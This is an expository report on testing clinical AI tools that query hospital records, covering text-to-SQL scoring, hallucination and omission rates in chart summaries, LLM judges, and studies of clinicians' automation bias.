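Suppose a tool receives 100 questions, handles 85 correctly, needlessly declines 6 and gets 9 wrong. With no penalty for wrong answers (*c* = 0), it scores 85%. If each wrong answer cancels out ten correctly handled questions (*c* = 10), it scores (85 − 90) ÷ 100, or −5%.

A tool that declined every question would score 20% on the EHRSQL test at any penalty, because about a fifth of the questions are unanswerable. If the same share of the 100 questions in the example were unanswerable, a penalty *c* above about 7.2 would make the example tool score lower than one that declined every question.

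The best of the eight teams that completed the shared task scored 88.17% at *c* = 0 and 81.32% at *c* = 10. The difference corresponds to 8 wrong answers in 1,167 questions. The team also declined about 130 questions it should have answered. The last-placed team's score fell from 14.14% to −713.37%. The organizers cautioned that one effective method, adjusting the model with the test questions, might not carry over to live use.

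The hospital has to choose the penalty *c*, because no formula can determine how much harm a wrong answer does. A count of empty beds might deserve a low penalty, and the warfarin list a high one. The penalty also sets how sure the tool should be before it answers. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, while declining an answerable question earns zero. Answering scores at least as well as declining only if *p* is at least *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1 and 90% when *c* is 9.

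A rule like this works only if the software can estimate *p*. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained two small classifiers to estimate *p* from the model's working notes, its queries and the database's output. They tested GPT-4o and four smaller models, all now old, on an earlier version of EHRSQL. Without the classifiers, GPT-4o answered 84% of the questions and got 54% of those answers right. It answered a third of the unanswerable questions.

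With the monitor and a penalty of 1, the tool answered 55% of the questions and got 69% of those answers right. Per 100 questions, that is about 22 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones than without the monitor. At a penalty of 9, the monitor withheld nearly everything. Song and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested was reliable enough to use at that level. Training the monitor required thousands of past questions with known answers, which a hospital would have to collect for its own database.

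### Letting the model do the counting

Some tools put rows of data directly into the model's input instead of using SQL. When a clinician asks a chart assistant how many times something occurred, the model may count by reading the rows.

In *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026) compared having models read tables with having them write code. They built tables of 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns from emergency department visits at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Nine models answered 32,950 queries. Some were counts of the rows that met one condition, and others combined several conditions with an exclusion.

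Reading even these small tables produced many errors. GPT-4o was right 68.6% of the time on simple counts and 49.4% on combined conditions. When instructed to reason step by step, it reached about 77% on both. Accuracy fell as the tables grew, with GPT-4o dropping from about 95% on the smallest to below 60% on the largest. Extra columns lowered accuracy much less than extra rows.

When the models instead wrote a short Python program for a computer to run, GPT-4o and the two Qwen 2.5 models were nearly always right. Other models often returned code in a form the researchers' software could not run, a failure that is at least visible to the user. Llama 3.3 70B, which had done best at reading when told to reason step by step, failed this way in 98% of attempts.

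The code results come from only 450 of the 32,950 queries and cover only the combined conditions. Klang and colleagues also excluded records with missing data, so a case like patient D could not arise.

All nine models are old, and newer ones read tables better. *EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025) tested models on counting, averaging and adding up values in artificial patient records without code. GPT-4.1 scored between 48% and 56% on the three tasks, and Gemini 2.5 between 82% and 92%. Even at 92%, about one answer in twelve is wrong, whereas a database does these calculations exactly. In the 2026 EHR-Complex results, models could use SQL and Python for the arithmetic, but they still failed on many questions because their queries selected the wrong patients.

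### What the remedies catch and what they cost

For the questions that matter most, one remedy is for the hospital's analysts to write and test query templates in advance, with blanks for details such as the ward, the drug and the number of days. The model then picks a template and fills in the blanks instead of writing SQL. For the warfarin list, the tested query would include patient D every time. Staff would still have to watch for the wrong template or a wrong value, such as 30 days instead of 3. M3 includes ready-made functions of this kind for intensive-care stays and laboratory results.

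With templates, clinicians can ask only the questions someone foresaw, and analysts must update the templates whenever the database changes. A fully tested template is still worth the effort for a list that a ward uses every day. A looser approach uses templates only for the wording of the question. *KU-DMIS at EHRSQL 2024* describes a system that rewrites each question in a standard form before a model writes the SQL. Its team came fourth of eight in the shared task, with about 15 wrong answers in 1,167.

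Showing the SQL beside the answer takes almost no work and lets an analyst find the fault later, but it does little for most clinicians. The physicians in the study of clarifying questions used hospital records almost daily, but few knew much SQL. They could more easily check row counts and a plain sentence about what the query did. For the faulty warfarin query, the tool could print "10 patients take warfarin, 9 have an INR on file, 2 are overdue". Anyone who read that line could see that the tenth patient was missing.

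Row counts would not expose every error. If the query missed two patients whose drug was listed under its brand name, the first count would be 8 patients instead of 10, and only someone who knew the ward would notice. The software should also compute the counts with fixed code, because a model that misread the question could produce counts that match its mistake.

A clarifying question catches ambiguity before the query runs. If Claude had asked whether "current patients" meant those still in hospital, it probably would not have answered 44. In the study by Lee, Yoo and colleagues, users resolved 40 of the 42 clarification exchanges, 36 of them in a single round. The other two came at the end of a session and got no reply. The physicians rated the tool that asked questions 85.9 on average on a standard 0-to-100 usability scale, compared with 68.2 for one that guessed the meaning and explained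 its guess. Ten of the 14 physicians trusted the results more from the tool that asked questions.

The study measured what physicians thought of the tool and did not compare the accuracy of the two versions. Some participants complained that the tool asked too many questions, and two would have preferred the guessing version for simple requests. A busy clinician may also click through a question without reading it. Clarifying questions would not have helped patient D, because the pharmacist's request was clear and the error was in the SQL.

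The tool also has to detect when a question is ambiguous. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes writing several queries for each possible reading of a question and comparing the answers. If the answers differ between readings, the question is ambiguous and the tool should ask the clinician which reading they meant. If the answers differ within one reading, the model is unreliable on that question, and asking the clinician will not help.

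The last remedy is a second check on the finished query. In its simplest form, the software sends the database's error message back to the model and lets it try again. Saxer and colleagues found that this removed the database errors but increased the number of wrong results, which a user could not recognize as failures.

A fuller check gives a second model the question, the query and a description of the database. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tests this step with 4,200 items from three hospital databases. A quarter of the items pair a question with a correct query, and another quarter pair a question with a wrong one. The rest pair an ambiguous or unanswerable question with the kind of query a model would write if it always tried to answer. The checker has to keep the query, correct it, or report that the question is ambiguous or unanswerable.

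With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker, most methods kept more than 95% of the correct queries but repaired only about half of the wrong ones. They recognized between 32% and 39% of the ambiguous questions. They did worst on errors that required restructuring the whole query, repairing at most 31% of them. GPT-5 mini, with its best overall method, kept 93.2% of the correct queries and repaired 68.1% of the wrong ones. It recognized 68.5% of the ambiguous questions and 89.0% of the unanswerable ones.

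The check helps more when the first model is weaker, and it adds at least one model call per question. Suppose 90 of 100 queries are correct before the check. At the rates for GPT-5 mini, the checker would repair about seven of the ten wrong queries, but it would also make about four correct queries wrong and decline to answer two questions that had correct queries. The number of wrong answers would fall from ten to about seven, and the number of right answers would hardly change. SCARE has equal numbers of each kind of item, so a hospital would have to measure the rates on its own questions.

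A tool can also have several models write the query independently and answer only if they agree. One team in the EHRSQL task required three models to agree and made about 9 mistakes in 1,167 questions, but needlessly declined about 194. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct query when the models misread the question in the same way. In M3, one question asked how many patients had received a "serology/blood" test, which is the exact name of one specimen type in the database. Claude and gpt-oss-20B both took it to mean blood tests in general and reported 41 and 40 patients, while the reference answer was 8.

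## Checking what the model writes from a patient's chart

When a clinician asks about one patient, the model usually writes the answer from the notes and results in its input. Even if that input is complete and belongs to the right patient, the answer can contain false statements or leave out something important. These errors need different tests because a reviewer can look up a statement in the chart, but has to read the chart to find what is missing.

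### One short answer and its errors

Suppose the chart of a 71-year-old woman contains these entries:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| 3 March, emergency note | Breathless for two days. Penicillin caused throat swelling in 2019. Takes ibuprofen for knee pain. |
| 4 March, laboratory | Creatinine 1.9 mg/dL (1.1 in January) |
| 4 March, ward note | Probable chest infection, started doxycycline. Stopped ibuprofen because kidney function is worse. |

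A doctor taking over a patient's care asks for a summary, and the tool replies: "71-year-old woman with asthma, admitted with breathlessness and a probable chest infection. Creatinine has risen to 2.9 mg/dL, and the team has stopped her ibuprofen." Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

The asthma is a hallucination because nothing in the chart mentions it. The creatinine of 2.9 is an inaccuracy because it contradicts the laboratory result. Both are unsupported claims. The reply also leaves out the penicillin allergy, an omission that could kill the patient if the new doctor changes the antibiotic.

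Whether a missing fact counts as an omission depends on the question. If the doctor had asked only why the team stopped the ibuprofen, the answer would not need to mention the allergy. Reviewers may also disagree about whether the summary should have mentioned doxycycline.

Researchers classify errors in different ways. Shah and colleagues at Stanford count turning a probable diagnosis into a definite one in a summary as an inaccuracy. Other studies use "hallucination" for any false statement, including one that contradicts the source. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. These rates are often not comparable because studies define the term differently.

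### Checking claims with a second model

Clinicians can't check every sentence a heavily used tool writes, so hospitals use a second language model, called a judge, to check the text. Stanford and Duke adapted a method from *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). A model splits the generated text into single claims, such as "the patient has asthma", and the patient's notes into single facts. For each claim, software retrieves the facts closest in meaning or wording, and the judge decides whether they support the claim, fail to support it, or do not address it.

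One example is a summary about a man with infected bile ducts. It yielded 30 claims, and the judge accepted 27. One of the rejected claims was that doctors had put him on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock, when the notes showed they had done so for a procedure. The patient did have septic shock and did go on a ventilator, so a reader who remembered both facts might not notice that the reason was wrong.

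The method would find seven claims in the invented summary (age, sex, asthma, breathlessness, probable infection, creatinine and ibuprofen) and reject two. It would not check the allergy, because the summary contains no claim about it.

To test the judge, 25 clinicians labeled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labeling each one. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. On single claims from model-written summaries, the clinicians agreed with one another 88.5% of the time, and the judge agreed with their combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time.

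These percentages are high mainly because most claims are true and easy to confirm. On claims that at least one clinician marked as not supported, agreement between clinicians fell to 34%. When three reviewers split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so 34% suggests that all three seldom rejected the same claim. A judge that matches clinicians 92.7% of the time overall could still be unreliable on the few claims that matter most.

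### ChatEHR's error rates

Shah and colleagues checked ChatEHR with a variant of this method. They cut each summary into overlapping 500-character passages rather than single claims. For each passage, the software retrieved up to 200 similar passages from the patient's record, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the retrieved passages supported every clinical fact in the summary passage. A further prompt was used to sort the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies and to grade the worst harm they could cause.

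The team checked 719 summaries that clinicians had requested between September and December 2025. On average, each contained 2.33 unsupported claims, made up of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Half had one or none, so the other half must have averaged about four. An earlier sample of 447 summaries, from the last month of the pilot, averaged 2.49.

These figures cover only summaries, which made up 30% of the replies in the sample. A short answer to a factual question contains fewer claims and probably fewer errors, but a clinician may be more likely to base a treatment decision on it alone. The method also does not count omissions.

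Shah and colleagues reviewed errors from the pilot by hand and found that most fell into a few types. Some summaries put events in the wrong order. If a summary placed a scan before the operation it followed, for example, a doctor might mistake the effects of surgery for the original disease. Other summaries confused laboratory results, vital signs or other numbers, as with the invented creatinine of 2.9.

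Some summaries attributed an action to the wrong person. If a summary credits a cardiologist with a medical student's suggestion, the next doctor may follow it without question. Other summaries misstated the purpose of a set of tests, for example by describing a lung investigation as a heart investigation. A reader could wrongly conclude that someone had already ruled out heart disease.

In all of these cases, most of the words in the false statement may appear in the chart. A reviewer who searches for a drug or test name will find it and may stop there. To catch the error, the reviewer has to read the source passage and check its date, person or reason against the statement.

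### How often the judge is wrong

At Duke, Gao and colleagues ran a similar check on 70 outputs that Scout wrote for the tasks in their trial. They split each output into single claims and used Stanford's prompts, but with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, or about 0.73 errors per output, and flagged no errors in 47 of the 70.

The team then checked by hand every claim in the outputs for five patients. Of 187 claims, the judge had accepted 170, and the reviewers agreed with all 170 decisions. It had flagged the other 17 as unsupported, but the chart supported 11 of these. In several cases, the judge had missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited. In others, it had flagged a clinically correct paraphrase or the absence of information that the task did not require.

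Of the six remaining flagged claims, two were true but lacked a proper citation, and four were wrong. The errors included relying on an old finding that newer documents contradicted and listing symptoms under the wrong category. The reviewers found no claim that was completely unrelated to the chart's contents.

If the judge at Stanford raised false alarms at the same rate, only 6 of every 17 claims it flagged would be unsupported, and the average of 2.33 per summary would fall to about 0.8. Counting only factually wrong claims (4 of 17) would lower it to about 0.5.

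This is only a rough guide. The audit covered five patients and a different tool, and the two hospitals used different judge models. With 17 flagged claims, the 95% confidence interval for the share that were truly unsupported runs from 14% to 62%, which would put the Stanford figure between 0.3 and 1.4. Even that range is too narrow, because claims about the same patient are not independent.

Stanford's method may also raise more false alarms than Duke's. For each passage of a summary, its judge receives at most 200 record passages of 500 characters each, or about 100,000 characters in total. In a very long record, the evidence for a true claim may be outside that selection, and the judge would then flag the claim.

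The judge could also miss errors. The reviewers found none among the 170 accepted claims, but a sample of that size cannot exclude a miss rate of nearly 2%. Each output contained about 34 accepted claims, so the judge could be missing up to 0.6 errors per output. A hospital that uses a judge should therefore have clinicians check some of the claims it accepts as well as those it flags.

### OpenAI's 99.1%

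When OpenAI released its connection to Epic in September 2026, it reported that physicians had rated 99.1% of responses safe. That figure comes from 4,363 ratings across 27 clinical uses, including pre-visit review, medication review and handoff summaries, so about 39 ratings were not "safe".

Several physicians may have rated the same answer, and OpenAI did not publish the number of answers, so the share of answers rated unsafe can't be calculated. If three physicians rated each answer, there were about 1,450 answers. The 39 unfavorable ratings could then have come from as few as 13 answers (0.9%), if all three physicians considered each one unsafe, or as many as 39 (2.7%), if only one physician did.

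ChatEHR's users asked about 300 questions a day in its first months. At that volume, a tool that gave unsafe answers to 0.9% of questions would give two or three a day.

OpenAI also did not define "safe" or explain whether the physicians compared each response with the full chart. A physician who read only the invented summary would have no reason to call it unsafe, because nothing in the text shows that an allergy is missing. A response can also be called safe and still contain errors. At Duke, the judge flagged 51 errors and found that none would cause even moderate harm. By that standard every output was safe, although a third contained a flagged error.

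The 99.1% suggests that obviously dangerous answers are uncommon. It cannot be compared with Stanford's 2.33, which is based on claims, and it doesn't measure omissions. A hospital considering the product should ask for the number of separate answers, the definition the raters used, and the 39 unfavorable ratings.

### Why omissions are harder to measure

To find an omission, a reviewer has to read the record, decide which facts matter for the question, and look for each one in the answer. That takes much longer than checking the claims in a summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) estimated that finding every omission in their study would have meant reading about 580 sentences per hospital admission, which was more than they could manage.

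Language models used as judges are bad at noticing when a note leaves out a fact. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a correct note and a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, it scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

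Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several runs did not make the judges usable. Performance improved when the software first listed the facts in the source and then checked whether each appeared in the note. One version of this approach detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes. Another detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Each note described a single consultation, and a chart covering several years would probably be harder to check.

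Omissions may also matter more than false statements. A clinician who reads that a patient has asthma can doubt it, ask the patient or check the citation. If the answer omits an allergy, the clinician has no statement to question and no citation to check.

### What the studies of omissions found

The largest manual count of errors comes from a study of note writing rather than record queries. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes, one for each of 25 primary-care consultations under each of 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

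They reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, but the two percentages have different denominators. The hallucination rate is the share of sentences in the notes (191 of 12,999), and the omission rate is the share of sentences in the consultations (1,712 of 49,590). It is easier to compare errors per note:

| | Per note | Major | Major per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.42 | 44% | 0.19 |
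| Omissions | 3.8 | 16.7% | 0.64 |

The notes studied by Asgari and colleagues contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, because omissions were much more common overall. Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, and their conclusion that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm is true of a single error.

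The averages also include set-ups that worked badly. When GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts before writing, it made 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, up from 4 under an earlier set of instructions. The best two set-ups produced one or two major hallucinations in 25 notes, but one had no major omissions and the other had ten. The model is now old, and a consultation is much shorter than a hospital record, so the study is better evidence that instructions affect both kinds of error than of how often a current query tool makes them.

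Studies published in 2026 also point to omissions in chart summaries. In the San Diego test of Epic's older summary tool, Kahl and colleagues counted 46 physicians' comments about missing information and 5 about hallucinations or other false statements. One physician noted that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was listed in one of the summarized notes. The tool could read very little text at once, which probably explains some of the omissions. The counts include only problems that the physicians noticed and chose to write down.

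Lin and colleagues looked for omissions more systematically. They trained a model on 5,000 past admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would include in a summary of the hospital stay. A language model then checks which of the 100 highest-ranked sentences a new summary does not cover.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries for 25 admissions, and two clinicians reviewed the ten top-ranked possible omissions for each. The summaries had an average of 5.6 omissions confirmed by at least one clinician and 2.8 confirmed by both. In 24 of the 25 summaries, the clinicians agreed on at least one omission.

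The true number could be higher, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates per summary. It could also be lower, because each candidate came with a short model-written explanation that may have swayed the clinicians, and the set contained no decoys to show how readily they would confirm a trivial one. The two clinicians also disagreed on half of the 141 candidates that at least one of them confirmed.

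Omissions become more common as records get longer. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had one model write summaries of five kinds of document and another label the errors. In radiology reports averaging eight sentences, 9.3% of the source sentences were important but missing from the summary. In hospital records averaging 359 sentences, the figure was 61%. The share of unsupported sentences in the summaries rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%.

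The 61% is less alarming than it looks, because a summary a tenth as long as its source has to leave most of it out, and notes repeat information, so one missing fact can count several times. A model also assigned the labels, using one clinician's summary as a guide to what mattered. The increase with length is still a reason to test a query tool on the hospital's longest charts.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a 2025 study of 100 emergency visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, which suggests that the typical omission does little damage. Lin and colleagues cite its finding that 47% of GPT-4's summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. A rare omission could still kill a patient even if the average harm is low, so a local test should grade errors individually instead of averaging them.

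### Choosing questions for a local test

Published error rates come from other hospitals' tools, records and users, so each hospital needs to test its own tool. The test questions should be clinicians' own, taken from pilot logs or collected on the wards. At Stanford, about 30% of queries were for a summary and 28% were for a review of the record, for example to check whether the patient had recently had chemotherapy.

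A random sample of real questions will contain few dangerous ones, so the hospital should add a separate set about subjects such as allergies, anticoagulants, and implants that make an MRI scan unsafe. It should report results for each set separately, because a combined error rate would describe neither ordinary use nor the dangerous questions. Both sets should include long charts and some questions that the chart cannot answer.

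In Duke's trial, senior physicians wrote the tasks around patients they already knew, so they had a good idea of what a complete answer should contain. Testers could choose charts the same way. They should save a copy of each chart as it stood when they asked the question, since a later note could change the correct answer.

### Writing the reference answers

A discharge summary is an imperfect answer key for checking a model's output, because documents that clinicians write in the course of their work have gaps too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

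A better reference is a list of single facts taken directly from the chart, each with its source and date. For every question, two clinicians should separately mark which facts an answer must contain and which are optional, and a third should settle disagreements, all before any of them sees the tool's answer. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who compared a summary with its source without other help found only about half of the omissions.

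A language model can save time by drafting the list of facts. When Fox and colleagues tested their automated extraction on invented consultations, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human writers had recorded. Clinicians would still have to remove trivial items and check that nothing important is missing, particularly in a long chart.

A reviewer with the list only has to look for each essential fact in the answer. To find false statements, the judge can sort the claims first so that a clinician can start with the ones it flags. An output like those in Duke's audit has about 37 claims, and at 2.4 minutes each, a clinician would need an hour and a half to check them all. The judge flagged only three or four per output, which would take less than ten minutes to check. The clinician can use some of the time saved to check a random sample of the claims the judge accepted.

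### Grading severity

Reviewers need written definitions of severity. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of details without them, the models barely agreed beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Two models given a written guide reached 0.66, although they were different models and graded more items.

The definition of "major" from the Asgari study is a good start, because it asks whether the error could change the diagnosis or management. Reviewers can then grade the worst plausible harm. Stanford's prompts use five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Applied to the invented summary, the grades might look like this:

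| Error | Type | Grade | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "with asthma" | Hallucination | Major: could change the treatment of breathlessness | Mild |
| Creatinine of 2.9 instead of 1.9 | Inaccuracy | Major: could lead to the wrong dose of a drug | Moderate |
| No mention of the penicillin allergy | Omission | Major: could lead to a prescription for penicillin | Death |
| No mention of doxycycline | Omission | Minor: the medication list shows it | Mild |

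The hospital could also record how hard each error would be to notice. Engineers include this in failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) developed a version for AI-written clinical text in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*. Scoring detection would rank the missing allergy even higher, because nothing in the summary shows that it was left out.

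### How many answers to test

The main result should be the share of answers with at least one major error. The average number of errors per answer can hide a few very bad answers. Claims within one answer are also not independent, so counting them separately overstates the sample size. For the same reason, ten questions about one patient provide less evidence than one question about each of ten patients.

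If 5 of 100 answers contain a major error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%. If 20 of 400 do, the observed rate is still 5%, but the interval narrows to about 3% to 8%. A sample of 100 answers is therefore large enough to identify a bad tool, but too small to distinguish a fairly good one from a very good one.

The hospital will want to see no major errors on the dangerous questions. Even then, as in the tests with synthetic patients, the number of answers limits what it can conclude. With 95% confidence, 19 correct answers in a row rule out a failure rate of 15% or more, 59 rule out 5%, and about 300 rule out 1%. For the same reason, Bedi and colleagues require at least 19 local documents for their method.

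## Testing whether clinicians catch wrong answers

Some errors will remain however carefully a hospital tests its tool, and hospitals and vendors rely on the clinician to catch them. Suppose the doctor taking over the 71-year-old woman's care reads the summary that gives the wrong creatinine and omits her penicillin allergy. To avoid a mistake, the doctor needs time to check, access to the source, a reason to doubt the answer, and the authority to disregard it.

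Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite similar conditions from recent work on human oversight of AI, which argues that having a clinician present is not enough. Clinicians may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output over their own checks or judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research.

Most of the evidence concerns tools that suggest diagnoses or treatments, and the results may not carry over to record query tools. A doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's symptoms, but can't tell from medical training alone whether a nurse gave enoxaparin last night. The doctor can usually look that up, however.

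### Time saved and time left for checking

Duke's randomized trial of Scout provides the most direct evidence about time spent. Gao and colleagues recruited 20 physicians, nurses and other staff from seven specialties. Each participant filled in a form for each of ten patients, such as a summary for a meeting on cancer treatment. They used Scout for five patients and only the EHR for the other five, and the researchers randomized which came first. With Scout, participants could check the answers in the tool or in the EHR.

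The typical time per case fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, or 37.6%. Senior physicians then scored the forms from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones involved Scout. The researchers had decided in advance to count Scout's quality as "not inferior" if they could rule out a drop of half a point or more. Average accuracy was 8.28 with Scout and 8.08 without it. Average completeness was 8.23 with Scout and 7.39 without it, so people who searched the chart by hand left out more.

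Participants nevertheless rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout (24.9 compared with 20.1, on a 100-point scale where lower is better). Gao and colleagues suggest that people may feel more confident about facts they found themselves. Lower confidence could be useful if it leads clinicians to check the chart.

The trial did not measure how much checking participants did. They stopped the clock when they felt comfortable having someone review the form for further action. At about 37 claims per output, six minutes allows less than ten seconds per claim. The clinicians who labeled claims for VeriFact needed far longer. Scout's evidence cards make checking faster, but participants probably checked only some of the claims.

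Clinicians on a busy ward may check even less. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental workload is high. If a hospital uses the minutes saved to schedule more patients, it also removes the time for checking.

### Why 200 cases say little about rare errors

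Scout was used in only 100 of the 200 cases. If one case in 1,000 led to a serious error, 100 cases would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. A trial would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Average scores can also hide a serious error. In Duke's scoring guide, a form with no clinically significant errors scores 8 for accuracy, and one with a wrong allergy status that could affect treatment scores 6. One such error among 100 forms would lower the average by 0.02 points, which is too small a change to detect when the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −0.20 to 0.61.

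The trial is good evidence that Scout saves time on this kind of work without an obvious loss of quality. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not show how many wrong answers participants would have caught.

### When the advice is wrong

Other researchers have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) and Sebin and Karaman Sebin both cite, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Systematically biased AI advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce this effect.

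More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

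The physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed advice got their first-choice diagnosis right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model. The training did not prevent the errors. It may have reduced them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

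Experience helps clinicians catch wrong answers, but even very experienced ones still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

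The study whose task most resembles a record query used AI-written draft replies to patients' messages. Biro and colleagues (2025), as summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

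These physicians had little reason to doubt the drafts. *One note in three* (2026) reports, from a workshop held by the UK medicines regulator, that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but clinicians may catch a smaller share of them.

Software can give clinicians a reason to doubt a wrong answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the average verdict of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians saw both signals together, so the trial cannot show which one helped, and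 a green light on a wrong answer could make physicians more likely to accept it.

The software can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on cases where the AI was inaccurate. Clinicians diagnosed 63% of these cases correctly on their own, 53% with the AI's advice and 62% when the software withheld it. But withholding advice also led clinicians to miss more conditions. This is a further reason for a query tool to explain why it declines to answer.

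### Free to disagree in Kenya

The two Kenyan studies examined advice given during real care. Their tool, AI Consult, was a decision-support system, not a record query tool. It sent the clinician's notes on the current visit to a language model, which suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. Most users were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, and all users could ignore the suggestions.

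In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review visits from July to September 2024. Clinicians appeared to adopt 67 of the 115 harmful suggestions (58%) in the final record, 25 fully and 42 partly. They followed only 22% of the suggestions that would have reduced an existing risk. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

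The 58% may overstate how often the tool misled clinicians. The reviewers rated 37 of the 115 suggestions as major safety concerns, and one reviewer contributed ten of these. A later audit found that many were matters of judgment. Most involved a failure to object, for example when the model endorsed a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. In such a case, the clinician followed their own plan, which the tool failed to correct. A query tool could fail in the same way by giving a wrong answer that matches what the doctor already believes.

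*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the later trial of 9,691 patients, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant.

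Fourteen patients in the group with the tool died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. But the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

The trial also shows that clinicians can be too skeptical. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model raised its most serious alert, and rated 918 of the alerts as safe and appropriate or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and since most of the advice was good, in many of these the clinician probably should have followed it more closely. A hospital that measures only how often clinicians reject the tool's answers would not know whether the rejected answers were wrong.

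These studies provide little evidence about the effect of authority, because all the clinicians in each study were equally free to disregard the advice. A trainee who doubts the tool's answer may still hesitate to delay a lumbar puncture that a senior doctor wants done immediately. A hospital can set a rule that anyone may stop a procedure to check the dose log, then test whether people use it when a trainee is skeptical and a senior doctor is impatient.

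There is some evidence that doctors in practice do not simply copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart. This suggests the chatbot did not change the doctors' decisions on a large scale. The comparison would not reveal a few copied errors, and the researchers did not plant any.

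### What source links can expose

Links to the source make checking easier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. In the faulty summary, a link beside the creatinine of 2.9 would open the laboratory result of 1.9, and a doctor who clicked it would see the error.

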